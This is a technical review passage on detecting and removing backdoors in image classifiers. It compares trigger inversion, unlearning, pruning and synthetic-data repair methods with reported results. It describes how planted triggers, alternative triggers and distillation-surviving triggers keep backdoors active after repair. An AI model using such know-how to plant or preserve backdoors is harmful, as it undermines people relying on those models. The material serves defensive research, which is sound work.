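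Guo and colleagues used a different test of whether fidelity helps with repair. They planted two backdoors with the same target class in one model, and TABOR and Neural Cleanse each found only one of the triggers. After they applied unlearning with the recovered trigger, TABOR found the second trigger in a traffic-sign model but not in an ImageNet model, and Neural Cleanse found it in neither. Guo and colleagues conclude that a high-fidelity trigger is enough to repair models that take small images. However, the experiment mainly shows that a second search can find a trigger the first one missed.

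### Recovering any trigger that works

Hwang and Seok drop visual fidelity altogether. Let $T_z$ be the change that a candidate trigger $z$ makes to an image, and let $X$ be a random image from outside the target class $t$. In what they call functional backdoor recovery, a candidate counts as a success if

$$\Pr\big[f(T_z(X)) = t\big] \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, such as 90%. A universal adversarial perturbation would also qualify if it were among the candidates, so this is a weaker standard than functional fidelity. It suits a defender who wants to know how others could misuse the model more than one who wants to know whether someone tampered with it.

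Accepting any working trigger can greatly reduce the number of queries the search needs. Hwang and Seok bound the number needed by a defender who draws candidates at random and tests each on several images. Suppose every candidate's success rate is at least 10 percentage points from the threshold, and the defender tolerates a 5% risk of failure. Then about 190,000 queries are enough if one candidate in 100 works, and about 15,000 if one in ten does.

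The success rates don't fully determine how many queries a cleverer search needs, though. Hwang and Seok constructed two families of models in which every candidate trigger has the same success rate. The labels that the model returns for *failed* triggers can rule out half of the main group of possible models at a time in the first family, but may rule out only one in the second. With 48 possible models, the best strategy needs at most 5 queries in the first family and 15 in the second. Both need 47 if the defender learns only whether each trigger worked. Hwang and Seok confirmed the predicted query counts on trained image classifiers, but the defender in this setting already knows the target class and the full list of possible models.

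Several triggers can work on the same model, which is a problem for repair. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that these alternative triggers are unavoidable. A network compresses each image into a smaller set of internal features, so many different changes to the image can move those features in the same direction. They estimate this "backdoor direction" as the average difference between the model's activations for images stamped with the trigger and for clean images. In one model, moving the activations of clean images in this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%.

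This suggests a more direct test of functional fidelity than the attack success rate. If a recovered trigger moves the activations in the same direction as the planted one, it probably uses the same backdoor. The test requires the planted trigger, so researchers can use it to compare recovery methods, but it can't help a defender who is still looking for the trigger.

Abad and colleagues then searched for alternative triggers, image changes that follow this direction but look different from the planted trigger. Two published repair methods had reduced the planted trigger's success rate to between 7% and 21%, but alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 87% of images. Even unlearning with the exact planted trigger often left alternatives that worked, so recovering a trigger's exact appearance doesn't guarantee a complete repair. Unlearning with alternative triggers also failed in three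 of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, where their success rate stayed above 95%.

These alternatives are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than they seem from the percentages. Each one is made for a single image, and changes made this way can also fool models that never had a backdoor. The backdoor direction also leads towards the target class, so an alternative that follows it could still be an ordinary adversarial example. A single alternative pattern that worked on most images would be more convincing, but Abad and colleagues leave the search for one to future work.

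Still, a low success rate for the planted trigger doesn't show that a repair has removed the whole backdoor, and nearly all the repair results for trigger inversion rely on that measure. DeepInspect might have an advantage because Chen and colleagues repair the model with many generated triggers instead of one. But they also measure repair by the planted trigger's success rate, so their results don't show whether using many triggers helps against alternative triggers.

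## Why inverted images distort the recovered trigger

How well a repair works also depends on the images the defender uses. In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor from a traffic-sign model with images inverted from the model itself. One set, made by GMI with a StyleGAN generator, looked almost perfect. Yet after a repair with these images, the attack success rate was on average more than ten times as high as after the same repair with clean images, and it varied widely between runs.

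The paper that introduced FRED traces the problems with inverted images to the model's behaviour around each image. Small changes to an inverted image easily flip the prediction, so a search for the trigger tends to find a universal perturbation before it finds the trigger. Small changes to the model's weights raise its loss on inverted images, so fine-tuning on these images harms accuracy. FRED generates images for which both the prediction and the loss are more stable.

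### Unlearning as a minimax problem

The repair method in these experiments was I-BAU, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*. It treats the search for a trigger and the repair as one problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\; H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\, f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big).$$

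The inner maximisation searches for a single change $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that most degrades the model's predictions across all $n$ images. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the correct labels $y_i$ despite that change. The search only has to make the correct labels unlikely, so it doesn't require the target class, and one search covers all classes. Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and TABOR fit the same formula, but they find the trigger first and then repair the model as a separate problem.

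Simply alternating between a universal perturbation and a repair step gave erratic results over 20 runs, partly because the inner search never quite reaches the maximum. I-BAU therefore uses the full gradient

$$\frac{dH}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta} + \Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta}.$$

The second term accounts for how the worst change shifts with the weights. At an exact maximum inside the size limit, $\partial H/\partial\delta$ is zero and the term vanishes, so it matters only when the search stops before reaching that maximum.

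With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate of seven backdoors from nearly 100% to between 3% and 18%. It took an average of 7 seconds to get the rate below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse and 394 for DeepInspect. The experiment was also another independent test of DeepInspect, this time with clean images. DeepInspect's repair left four of the seven backdoors with success rates between 29% and 62%.

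I-BAU can also work with few images. Against a watermark trigger, 100 clean images were enough to reduce the attack's success rate to 4.0%, although accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. For a linear model, Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on how much the error on new trigger-carrying inputs can exceed the error on the $n$ reference images. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the proof assumes that the reference images come from the same distribution as the new inputs. Inverted images don't satisfy this assumption, however many the defender generates.

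### Small changes to the image

I-BAU starts each search from $\delta=0$ and increases the loss step by step. In a backdoored model, the search can increase the loss by moving towards the trigger or towards a universal perturbation. If the perturbation is smaller than the trigger, the search probably finds it first, and the repair then trains the model to resist a change that has little to do with the backdoor.

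Model inversion produces images that the model classifies with high confidence, but it doesn't control how quickly that confidence falls when the image changes. Suppose a two-class model assigns two images to the right class with 99% confidence, which means that the right class's score is 4.6 higher than the other's. If each unit of change reduces this lead by 0.5 for the first image and by 2 for the second, it takes a change of size 9.2 to flip the first prediction but only 2.3 to flip the second. A person might see no difference in quality between the two images.

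Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing the size (norm) of the change that the search recovered from each set of images:

| Images | Norm of the recovered change | Compared with clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | |
| GMI | 32.2 | 22% smaller |
| GMI with StyleGAN | 35.7 | 14% smaller |
| FRED | 39.2 | 5% smaller |

They also computed the best universal perturbation for each set and gradually scaled it up. The clean images needed a stronger perturbation than the GMI images before the model misclassified the same share of them.

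These norms measure how easily the search can flip the model's predictions on each set, but not how closely the recovered changes match the planted trigger. Chen and colleagues don't report the planted trigger's norm for comparison, or compare the recovered changes with it in position, shape or colour. So FRED's 39.2 means that predictions on its images are almost as hard to flip as those on clean images, but it isn't evidence of visual fidelity.

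### What fragile images do to the outlier test

Fragile images could also hide a backdoor from a detector that compares trigger sizes. In the earlier DeepInspect example, the suspect class had a trigger of size 6, the other nine had triggers between 20 and 30, and the deviation factor was 4.99. Suppose the defender repeats the search on fragile images and gets these sizes instead:

$$6,\ 8,\ 9,\ 9.5,\ 10,\ 10.5,\ 11,\ 11.5,\ 12,\ 13$$

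The planted trigger still gives 6, but the clean classes now need much smaller changes. The median is 10.25, and the five sizes below it lie 4.25, 2.25, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25 away. The median of these deviations is 1.25, which becomes 1.85 after multiplying by 1.4826, so the factor is

$$\frac{10.25-6}{1.85} = 2.29 .$$

The test still flags the class, but only just. If the nine other sizes each fell by another 1, the factor would be 1.75 and the model would pass. Dong and colleagues' rule of thumb, which flags a size below a quarter of the median, already misses the class because a quarter of 10.25 is 2.56.

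This example exaggerates the effect Chen and colleagues measured. If the nine clean sizes in the original example shrank by 22%, as the recovered norm did with GMI, their spread would shrink too, and the factor would fall only from 4.99 to 4.52. This small drop may help explain why B3D-SS detected backdoors almost as well with synthetic images as B3D did with clean ones. Chen and colleagues didn't run an outlier test, and their norms come from a search without a target class, so the effect on detection is a guess.

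### Small changes to the weights

Training adjusts the weights until the gradient of the loss on the training images with respect to the weights is close to zero. In the traffic-sign model, the L1 norm of this gradient was at most 0.001 for 90% of the clean images. For images that GMI reconstructed, with or without StyleGAN, the norm varied more and was generally higher.

An image with a large gradient moves the weights away from the values that suited the original data. Fine-tuning on many such images makes the model forget part of what it learned, and in these experiments the accuracy on real traffic signs dropped quickly. This harms the repair even if the search found the right trigger.

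### How FRED generates stable images

FRED searches the latent space of a generator trained on public auxiliary data, as GMI does, and adds a loss for each kind of instability:

$$L_{\text{dp}}(z,\delta) = -\cos\big(f(G(z)),\, f(G(z)+\delta)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{mp}}(z) = \big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(y, f_\theta(G(z))\big)\big\rVert_1$$

The data-perturbation loss $L_{\text{dp}}$ is the negative cosine similarity between the model's output scores before and after adding a change $\delta$ to the image. If the scores stay the same, the loss is $-1$, its lowest value. If $\delta$ changes the scores from $(4,1)$ to $(1,4)$, the loss rises to $-0.47$. The model-perturbation loss $L_{\text{mp}}$ is the size of the weight gradient, measured at the weights of the backdoored model. Minimising it requires the gradient of a gradient, so each step takes more computation than in GMI.

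In a first test, Chen and colleagues used random noise for $\delta$ and tried each loss separately. As the weight of $L_{\text{dp}}$ rose a hundredfold, the attack success rate after repair fell from 27% to 2%, but accuracy remained between 72% and 82%. With $L_{\text{mp}}$, accuracy was 94% to 97%, but the attack still worked on 37% to 49% of images.

Random noise rarely hits on the most damaging change, so the full method searches for that change while it generates the images. It processes one class at a time in batches of 40, starting with random latent vectors $z$ and $\delta=0$. Each of the 4,500 iterations has three steps:

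1. Take a temporary step from $z$ that lowers $L_{\text{dp}}$, so that the images better withstand the current $\delta$.
2. Adjust $\delta$ to raise $L_{\text{dp}}$ on these temporary images.
3. Go back to the original $z$ and take a step that lowers the total loss, using the new $\delta$.

The total loss combines GMI's prior and classification terms with the two new ones. Because of the temporary step, $\delta$ has to disrupt images already adjusted to its previous version. Solving the inner problem completely would take far too long, because every candidate $\delta$ would need a new batch of images.

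In a backdoored model, $\delta$ could turn into the planted trigger, because the trigger, like $\delta$, is a single change that disrupts the output on nearly every image. FRED would then favour images on which the trigger works badly, making it harder to find in a later search on those images. The repair results suggest that this problem is uncommon, perhaps because the generator can produce few images that resist a well-trained trigger.

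Chen and colleagues also tested the losses separately in the complete repair. The table shows the attack success rate and then the clean accuracy:

| Model and backdoor | GMI | GMI + $L_{\text{mp}}$ | GMI + $L_{\text{dp}}$ | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, Trojan square | 10.1% / 86.5% | 8.6% / 92.7% | 8.3% / 89.3% | 5.9% / 94.5% |
| Faces, Trojan watermark | 26.1% / 70.5% | 3.3% / 72.3% | 1.6% / 70.6% | 2.9% / 83.5% |

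On traffic signs, $L_{\text{mp}}$ improved accuracy more than the other loss did, as intended, and the two losses reduced the attack success rate about equally. On faces, either loss alone reduced the attack success rate to a few per cent, but accuracy improved substantially only with both. The two kinds of instability are therefore less separate in practice than they are in the theory.

### Results on traffic signs

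For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues repaired traffic-sign models with I-BAU using 20 images per class (860 in total). They trained the generator on Chinese traffic signs, whereas the backdoored models classify German ones. The "public images" column gives results for using all of those Chinese signs directly, with labels from the backdoored model. The "pixel search" images come from the kind of inversion used in DeepInspect. CLP is a pruning method that uses no images.

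Each cell gives the attack success rate after repair and then the clean accuracy, both in per cent. Before repair, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time and clean accuracy was 94% to 98%.

| Backdoor | Clean images | Public images | Pixel search | GMI | FRED | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ invisible (changes few pixels) | 3 / 98 | 2 / 88 | 8 / 88 | 9 / 93 | 2 / 95 | 2 / 94 |
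| $L_2$ invisible (faint change) | 6 / 98 | 83 / 93 | 6 / 95 | 48 / 94 | 1 / 94 | 1 / 94 |
| Smooth (smooth, faint pattern) | 10 / 98 | 40 / 83 | 5 / 82 | 3 / 96 | 2 / 97 | 2 / 18 |
| WaNet (warps the image) | 5 / 94 | 34 / 26 | 97 / 17 | 16 / 81 | 5 / 94 | 99 / 1 |
| Input-aware (differs for each image) | 2 / 97 | 10 / 81 | 11 / 45 | 11 / 89 | 10 / 91 | 10 / 92 |
| Trojan square | 1 / 96 | 6 / 40 | 16 / 45 | 10 / 86 | 6 / 94 | 23 / 81 |
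| Trojan watermark | 1 / 96 | 30 / 47 | 9 / 62 | 30 / 84 | 9 / 87 | 12 / 87 |
| Blend (overlays a second picture) | 8 / 96 | 51 / 47 | 55 / 68 | 48 / 82 | 22 / 92 | 85 / 75 |

Although the pixel-search images look like noise, they left far fewer successful attacks than GMI's realistic images did for two of the backdoors, the $L_2$ invisible trigger and the Trojan watermark. Averaged over all eight backdoors, the attack success rate was 26% with pixel-search images and 22% with GMI. Accuracy differed much more, at 63% with pixel-search images and 88% with GMI, so on traffic signs realism mostly helped to preserve the classifier's accuracy. The pixel-search images failed worst on WaNet, where the repair ruined the model's accuracy and left the backdoor almost fully active.

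FRED did better than GMI on nearly every measure, but the paper's claim that it performs "on par with or even better than" the same number of clean samples is generous. FRED left a lower attack success rate than clean images against three backdoors, the same rate against WaNet, and a higher rate against the other four. The gap was largest for Blend, at 22% with FRED and 8% with clean images. Accuracy with FRED was the same as with clean images for WaNet and lower for all the others, by 9 percentage points for the Trojan watermark.

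On CIFAR-10, FRED had less of an advantage. Its attack success rates were within 6 points of GMI's for eight of nine backdoors. The exception was the Trojan square, at 6% with FRED and 28% with GMI. Accuracy after that repair fell from 94% to 71% with either kind of inverted image, and to 81% with clean images. On faces, the Blend backdoor survived every repair that kept the model usable. The attack still succeeded 44% of the time with clean images, 52% with FRED and 82% with GMI.

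Repair with pixel-search images reduced the accuracy of the face models from over 90% to between 12% and 18%. In the original DeepInspect results, repair with such images lowered the accuracy of the face models by at most 0.7 points. The models and face collections were different, and DeepInspect fine-tunes on a mixture of stamped and unstamped images, whereas I-BAU trains against the worst change it can find. So the experiment shows that DeepInspect's image source works badly with I-BAU on faces, but it isn't a replication of DeepInspect.

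### Neural Cleanse and TABOR on inverted images

I-BAU's inner search finds only an approximate trigger. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues also supplied the different image sets to Neural Cleanse and TABOR, which try to reconstruct the trigger itself. These are the attack success rates after repair on CIFAR-10:

| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse: clean | Pixel search | GMI | FRED | TABOR: clean | Pixel search | GMI | FRED |
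|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | 3.4% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Smooth | 43.4% | 89.3% | 58.6% | 45.5% | 34.9% | 84.1% | 65.5% | 47.7% |
| $L_0$ invisible | 3.3% | 90.7% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| $L_2$ invisible | 31.2% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 28.1% | 11.1% | 25.1% | 47.1% | 20.8% |
| Trojan square | 8.4% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 13.2% | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
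| Trojan watermark | 9.0% | 97.6% | 15.9% | 7.3% | 39.8% | 94.5% | 20.4% | 15.8% |

The clearest sign that poor images can lead the search to the wrong pattern is Neural Cleanse's result with pixel-search images. The Trojan square still worked on 99.1% of images, but the model kept an accuracy of 88.9%. The fine-tuning therefore did little damage, and the model most likely unlearned a pattern that had almost nothing to do with the backdoor. The same images were much more effective at removing that backdoor with I-BAU, which reduced its success rate to 37% but also reduced accuracy to 14%. Pixel-search images may also have led Neural Cleanse to the wrong pattern in the DeepInspect experiments.

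With FRED's images, Neural Cleanse came within about 2 points of its results with clean images, or beat them, for all six backdoors. TABOR did better with FRED's images than with clean ones on three backdoors and worse on the other three. But Chen and colleagues report only how well the repair worked. Comparing the recovered masks for the Trojan square with the planted one, as Pang and colleagues did in TrojanZoo, would have shown directly whether more stable images improve visual fidelity.

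### Pruning the model without images

CLP avoids the problem of fragile images by looking only at the weights. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the idea that a channel (one of the feature detectors in a convolutional layer) must react strongly to a small trigger if it is to serve the backdoor. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest possible ratio between the change in its output and the change in the image. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, it is at most

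$$\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the factor by which a set of weights can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share the product over the earlier layers, so CLP only has to compare the first factor. It removes every channel whose value is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average. If the average were 2.0 and the standard deviation 0.3, for example, $u=3$ would remove channels above 2.9.

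Zheng and colleagues pruned a CIFAR-10 model in 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Across seven backdoors, the average attack success rate fell to 2.81% and accuracy dropped by 0.67 points. The attack success rate fell to 0.56% for WaNet and 1.90% for Blend.

This is hard to reconcile with the traffic-sign results, where CLP failed on both. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the size of these triggers, arguing that a large change to the input can activate the backdoor without unusually sensitive channels. But WaNet and Blend also change the whole image in CIFAR-10. Another possible cause is the threshold $u$. Zheng and colleagues found that the best $u$ was about 9 for one architecture and 3 to 4 for most others, and that removing too many channels can raise the attack success rate back to 100%. An accuracy of 1% with an attack success rate of 99% would fit a model that has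 lost too many channels and assigns almost everything to the target class.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) later reported another such collapse, on CIFAR-10 itself. CLP left a WaNet model with 10.2% accuracy, about chance for ten classes, and a 100% attack success rate. CLP seems to work very well when the threshold suits the model, but a defender without clean images has no test set to check whether the threshold is suitable.

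In *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) train the model on random-noise images with random labels to *increase* its loss. The neurons whose weights change most tend to be the ones that also change most when the training uses poisoned images, so they prune those neurons. To recover the lost accuracy, they align the pruned model with the original layer by layer and average their weights. They report success against all seven attacks they tested. Noise can work here because the method only has to identify which weights change, but neither this method nor CLP gives the defender a trigger.

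### The choice of public data

FRED still depends on public auxiliary data for its generator. Chen and colleagues tested four sources of this data for a CIFAR-10 model with an input-aware backdoor. The distance in the table measures how much each source differs from the private data, even when the two share no classes.

| Generator trained on | Distance from CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate after repair | Clean accuracy |
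|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 itself | 324 | 1% | 87% |
| STL-10 | 3,486 | 5% | 85% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4,068 | 2% | 89% |
| Caltech-256 | 3,845 | 24% | 80% |

Tiny ImageNet was the farthest from CIFAR-10 but gave the highest accuracy, so distance doesn't explain the results. Chen and colleagues suspect that Caltech-256, with only 30,609 images, was too small to train the generator well. The experiment used only one model and one backdoor, so it can't separate the effects of size and content. Still, a defender probably shouldn't choose a public collection by similarity alone.

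Using public images directly worked much worse than training a generator on them. One reason is that a German traffic-sign model may assign few or none of the Chinese signs to some of its classes, which leaves few or no images for preserving those classes during repair. Inversion avoids this problem. On faces, models repaired with public images had accuracies of 2% to 6%.

### Adding one clean image per class

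A defender who has a single clean image of each class can use it to guide the inversion. FRED then adds a third loss,

$$L_{\text{con}}(z) = \sum_{x'} \big\lVert g(G(z)) - g(x')\big\rVert_2 ,$$

where $g$ gives the activations of the model's second-to-last layer and $x'$ runs over the clean images of the class. This pulls the generated images towards real ones in the features that the model uses, without requiring the pixels to match. Chen and colleagues generated 20 images per class this way and repaired the model with those and the clean one together. The table gives the attack success rate and then the clean accuracy:

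| Model and backdoor | 20 clean images per class | 1 clean image per class | 1 clean and 20 inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, Smooth | 1% / 98% | 100% / 93% | 0% / 98% |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 3% / 82% | 18% / 52% | 1% / 85% |
| Faces, Trojan watermark | 3% / 86% | 35% / 44% | 0% / 86% |

The mixture matched or slightly beat 20 clean images in all three cases. The small advantages may not mean much, because 20 clean images per class left the Smooth backdoor with a 10% success rate in the main comparison and 1% here. The improvement over a single clean image is far too large to be explained by that variation. Chen and colleagues didn't try one clean image with 20 from GMI, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from FRED's stability losses and how much from having more images.

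### A wider comparison of image sources

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared repairs using several kinds of images, each set 5% as large as the training set. Their synthetic images came from ordinary generative models and not from inverting the backdoored model, so the study tests realism without the instability that inversion may add. For a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, plain fine-tuning had these results:

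| Images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 1.9% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Synthetic | 3.2% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Similar photographs from ImageNet | 1.7% | 76.4% | 85.1% |

Fine-tuning on images from other sources removed this backdoor about as well as fine-tuning on held-out CIFAR-10 images, but lowered accuracy more. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found about fine-tuning on unfamiliar images, but it doesn't test their explanation of why trigger searches fail, because plain fine-tuning doesn't search for a trigger. Wei and colleagues also tried SAU, a repair method that does simulate triggers, and it brought the attack success rate below 2% with every kind of image. Ordinary synthetic images may therefore be more reliable than inverted ones, at least against an easy backdoor like BadNets.

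The last column shows the effect of their own method, Guided Input Calibration. It changes each pixel of an image by at most 0.1 so as to lower the backdoored model's loss on the image's label:

$$\min_{\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert_\infty\le 0.1}\; \ell\big(y_i,\, f(x_i+\epsilon_i)\big).$$

Calibration has the same objective as pixel-space model inversion, but it starts from an existing image and has to stay close to it. For the ImageNet photographs, calibration recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the attack success rate stayed at only 1.1%. But it can't correct every mismatch. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a repair with synthetic images left a BadNets model with 15.4% accuracy, and calibration raised this only to 39.6%.

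## Whether the recovered data contain the trigger

Inverted images could also spoil a repair if they contain the trigger. The trigger is a very effective way to make a backdoored model assign an input to the target class, so the inversion search may well find it. The attacker's stamped images were also part of that class's training data, so even a perfect reconstruction would include some images with the trigger.

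Only images inverted for the target class are at risk of containing a working trigger, because the model would assign any other image containing one to the target class, and the search would move away from it. Contamination of that one class is still enough to interfere with the repair, since fine-tuning then reinforces the link between the trigger and the target label. FRED's repairs used 20 traffic-sign images from each of 43 classes, so a fully contaminated target class would make up 2.3% of the images. When Zeng and colleagues deliberately contaminated 0.8% of a reference set for I-BAU, the attack still worked on 82% of images.

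The harm probably depends on how well the defender recovered the trigger. Unlearning also trains the model on correctly labeled images of all the other classes with the recovered trigger added. If the recovered trigger is exact, these images contradict the contaminated ones and far outnumber them. If it is approximate, the model can learn to ignore the approximation and still react to the real trigger.

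Detection is less affected, because the search for a trigger that makes the model predict the target class uses images of other classes, which don't contain a working trigger. Contaminated images could even make the target class stand out more. A candidate trigger for any other class would have to override the planted trigger in those images, so it might need to be larger.

### How a search could pick up the trigger

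The earlier two-pixel model can illustrate this with a third pixel, one that is black in every clean image. Suppose the backdoor reacts strongly to that pixel, so that the confidence in the target class is

$$f_t(x) = \sigma(2x_1 - x_2 + 8x_3).$$

A pixel search that starts from $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ has an initial confidence of 0.62 and a gradient of about $(0.470, -0.235, 1.88)$. One step of size 1 raises the third pixel to its maximum, white, and the confidence to 99.99%. The gradient is then almost zero, so the first two pixels stay near $(0.97, 0.27)$, and the search recovers the trigger without fully recovering the features of the class.

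A generator trained on clean images would produce $G(z) = (z, 1-z, 0)$. The model still reacts most strongly to the third pixel, but no value of $z$ can change that pixel. Generator-based inversion can therefore recover the trigger only if the generator can produce it.

### FRED's test for triggers

Chen and colleagues tested whether recovered data contain the trigger, using German traffic signs. They backdoored models with several attacks, including an invisible trigger, a smooth pattern, the Trojan square and WaNet's warping, and used FRED to generate 100 images per class, or 4,300 per model. They then trained a separate classifier to detect the trigger. Its training data included real signs and images from the generator, with and without the trigger, and it made no mistakes on a held-out test set. It found no trigger in any of FRED's images.

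FRED favours images whose classification is hard to change, and a target-class image with the trigger should be one of these. If the generator could produce such images, the search would have had a good chance of finding them. Chen and colleagues also tried to produce them deliberately by continuing the search from the finished images, now minimising the mean squared difference between each image and a copy of it with the trigger. The classifier still found no trigger. However, a small patch adds little to the mean squared difference, so this second search might have stalled early.

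Only 100 of the 4,300 images belong to the target class. Finding no trigger in them is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. In a repair set with 20 images per class, a 3% rate would mean less than one contaminated image on average. A bigger uncertainty is that the classifier learned to detect the trigger as the attacker stamps it, so it might miss a distorted version that still activates the backdoor.

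These results assume that the generator's own training images are clean. Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when some of those images carry the invisible trigger. When they stamped it on 1% or 2% of the images, the classifier again found no triggers in the inverted images, and when they stamped it on 50%, the detection rate was 2%. They cite earlier research showing that generators often leave out objects that are complex or rare in their training data, and conclude that an attacker would have to poison an unrealistically large share of the images.

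How reassuring the 2% is depends on which images it covers. If it refers to all 4,300, then 86 images contain the trigger. A working trigger can appear only in the target class, so all 86 could be among the 100 images in that class. If the 2% refers to the target class alone, only two images contain the trigger. That would be surprising, because a generator that learned its training data well should produce the trigger about half the time. This trigger's faintness may explain such a low rate, in which case a generator might reproduce a plain white square much more often.

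### A theorem about the generator's range

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why inversion with a clean generator doesn't recover triggers. They treat the generator's training as a game between the generator $G$ and the discriminator $D$, with the payoff

$$F(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{G}[D(x)].$$

The discriminator tries to raise $F$ by giving real images higher scores than generated ones, and the generator tries to lower it. The game is in equilibrium when neither side can improve its result by changing on its own. In an approximate equilibrium, each side could still improve slightly, by an amount on the order of $\varepsilon$. The theorem rests on four premises:

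1. The generator is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that moving the latent vector by a distance $r$ changes the image by at most $Lr$.
2. Latent vectors longer than some length $B$ produce only meaningless images. Images with the trigger still have a meaning, so they must come from shorter vectors.
3. Every image with the trigger is at a distance of at least 1 from every clean image.
4. Training has reached equilibrium.

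Suppose the generator can produce an image with the trigger from a latent vector $h$. By the first premise, every latent vector less than $1/L$ from $h$ produces an image less than 1 away from that image. By the third premise, none of these images is clean. A random latent vector falls in this region with some probability $q$. The discriminator could learn to reject these images without lowering the scores of real ones, and the generator could then do better by no longer producing them. The game was therefore not in equilibrium, which contradicts the fourth premise.

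This works for a perfect equilibrium, which real training doesn't reach. For an approximate one, the argument succeeds only if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-q'}{2}\left(\frac{1}{L\sqrt2}\right)^{p}\frac{e^{-B^2/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)},$$

where $p$ is the number of entries in the latent vector, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, and $q'$ allows for a share of exceptions to the third premise. Take $p=100$ and $L=1$, and choose the most favourable values for the rest, with $q'=0$ and $B$ close to 0. The right-hand side is then

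$$\frac{1}{2\cdot 2^{50}\cdot 50!} \approx 1.5\times10^{-80}.$$

No training run gets this close to equilibrium. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning can't represent a positive value below about $10^{-45}$.

Random latent vectors with 100 entries usually have a length of about 10, and a good generator turns most of them into recognisable images. $B=10$ is therefore realistic, and it lowers the bound further, to about $3\times10^{-102}$. The paper's evidence for the second premise is that images lose their meaning when the latent vector becomes a million times longer, but this evidence would allow a far larger $B$.

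The third premise can fail for faint triggers. In a 32×32 colour image with values between 0 and 1, changing every value by 0.01 moves the image a Euclidean distance of only 0.55.

Inversion could reach images with such a tiny probability because it follows the model's gradient towards the target class, whereas a defender who drew images at random would almost never see them. The theorem doesn't rule out these images for any generator that people can train, so the claim that generator-based inversion produces clean images depends on the trigger-detection experiment.

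### Inversion without a clean generator

DeepInspect's pixel search doesn't use a generator that would prevent the trigger from appearing in the images, and Chen and colleagues ran their trigger test on FRED's images, not DeepInspect's. Some indirect evidence suggests that a search without a clean generator can pick up triggers. For example, in the filter experiment by Zeng and colleagues, an inverted target-class image led the filter to choose only poisoned images. Images that contain the trigger could also explain why the Neural Cleanse repair with pixel-search images failed to remove the Trojan square, but so could a wrongly recovered trigger.

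Data-free distillation offers more evidence. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and data-free methods do this without the teacher's training data. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, distilled CIFAR-10 teachers that had ten different backdoors. The students didn't inherit the backdoors when distilled with 10,000 clean images, but with each of three data-free methods, three to eight of the ten backdoors passed to the student with an attack success rate above 90%.

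Two of these methods create synthetic images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ as much as possible. Images with the trigger fit this goal well, because the teacher responds to the trigger and a new student doesn't. But the third method also transferred backdoors, even though it uses only patches cut from a single image unrelated to the attack. The teacher's outputs on trigger-free images can therefore be enough to transfer a backdoor, so a backdoor in the student doesn't prove that the synthetic images contained the trigger.

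Hong and colleagues also examined the synthetic images themselves with a score that doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like:

$$S(x) = \log D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde T(x)\,\Vert\,T(x)\big).$$

$T$ is the teacher, $\tilde T$ is a copy with the channels in its last few layers shuffled, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their predictions differ. Shuffling usually changes a normal prediction, which relies on many channels, but often leaves a backdoor prediction intact because it relies on only a few. A low score therefore suggests a trigger. The score separated stamped from clean images with a detection score of 0.984 (0.5 is chance).

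Some of the synthetic images scored in the same range as images with the trigger, so they may contain a pattern that activates the backdoor, whatever it looks like. But synthetic images differ from photographs in other ways, and the model may classify some of them by a few strong features unrelated to the backdoor. The score would still be a useful addition to FRED's test because it might also detect distorted triggers.

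A trigger can also get lost when a method turns training data into synthetic images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) studies methods that compress a training set into a small synthetic one. Triggers added to the original images didn't always survive, so the paper's stronger attack re-optimises the trigger throughout the compression. In this setting the attacker controls how the synthetic data are made, whereas in model inversion the defender does.

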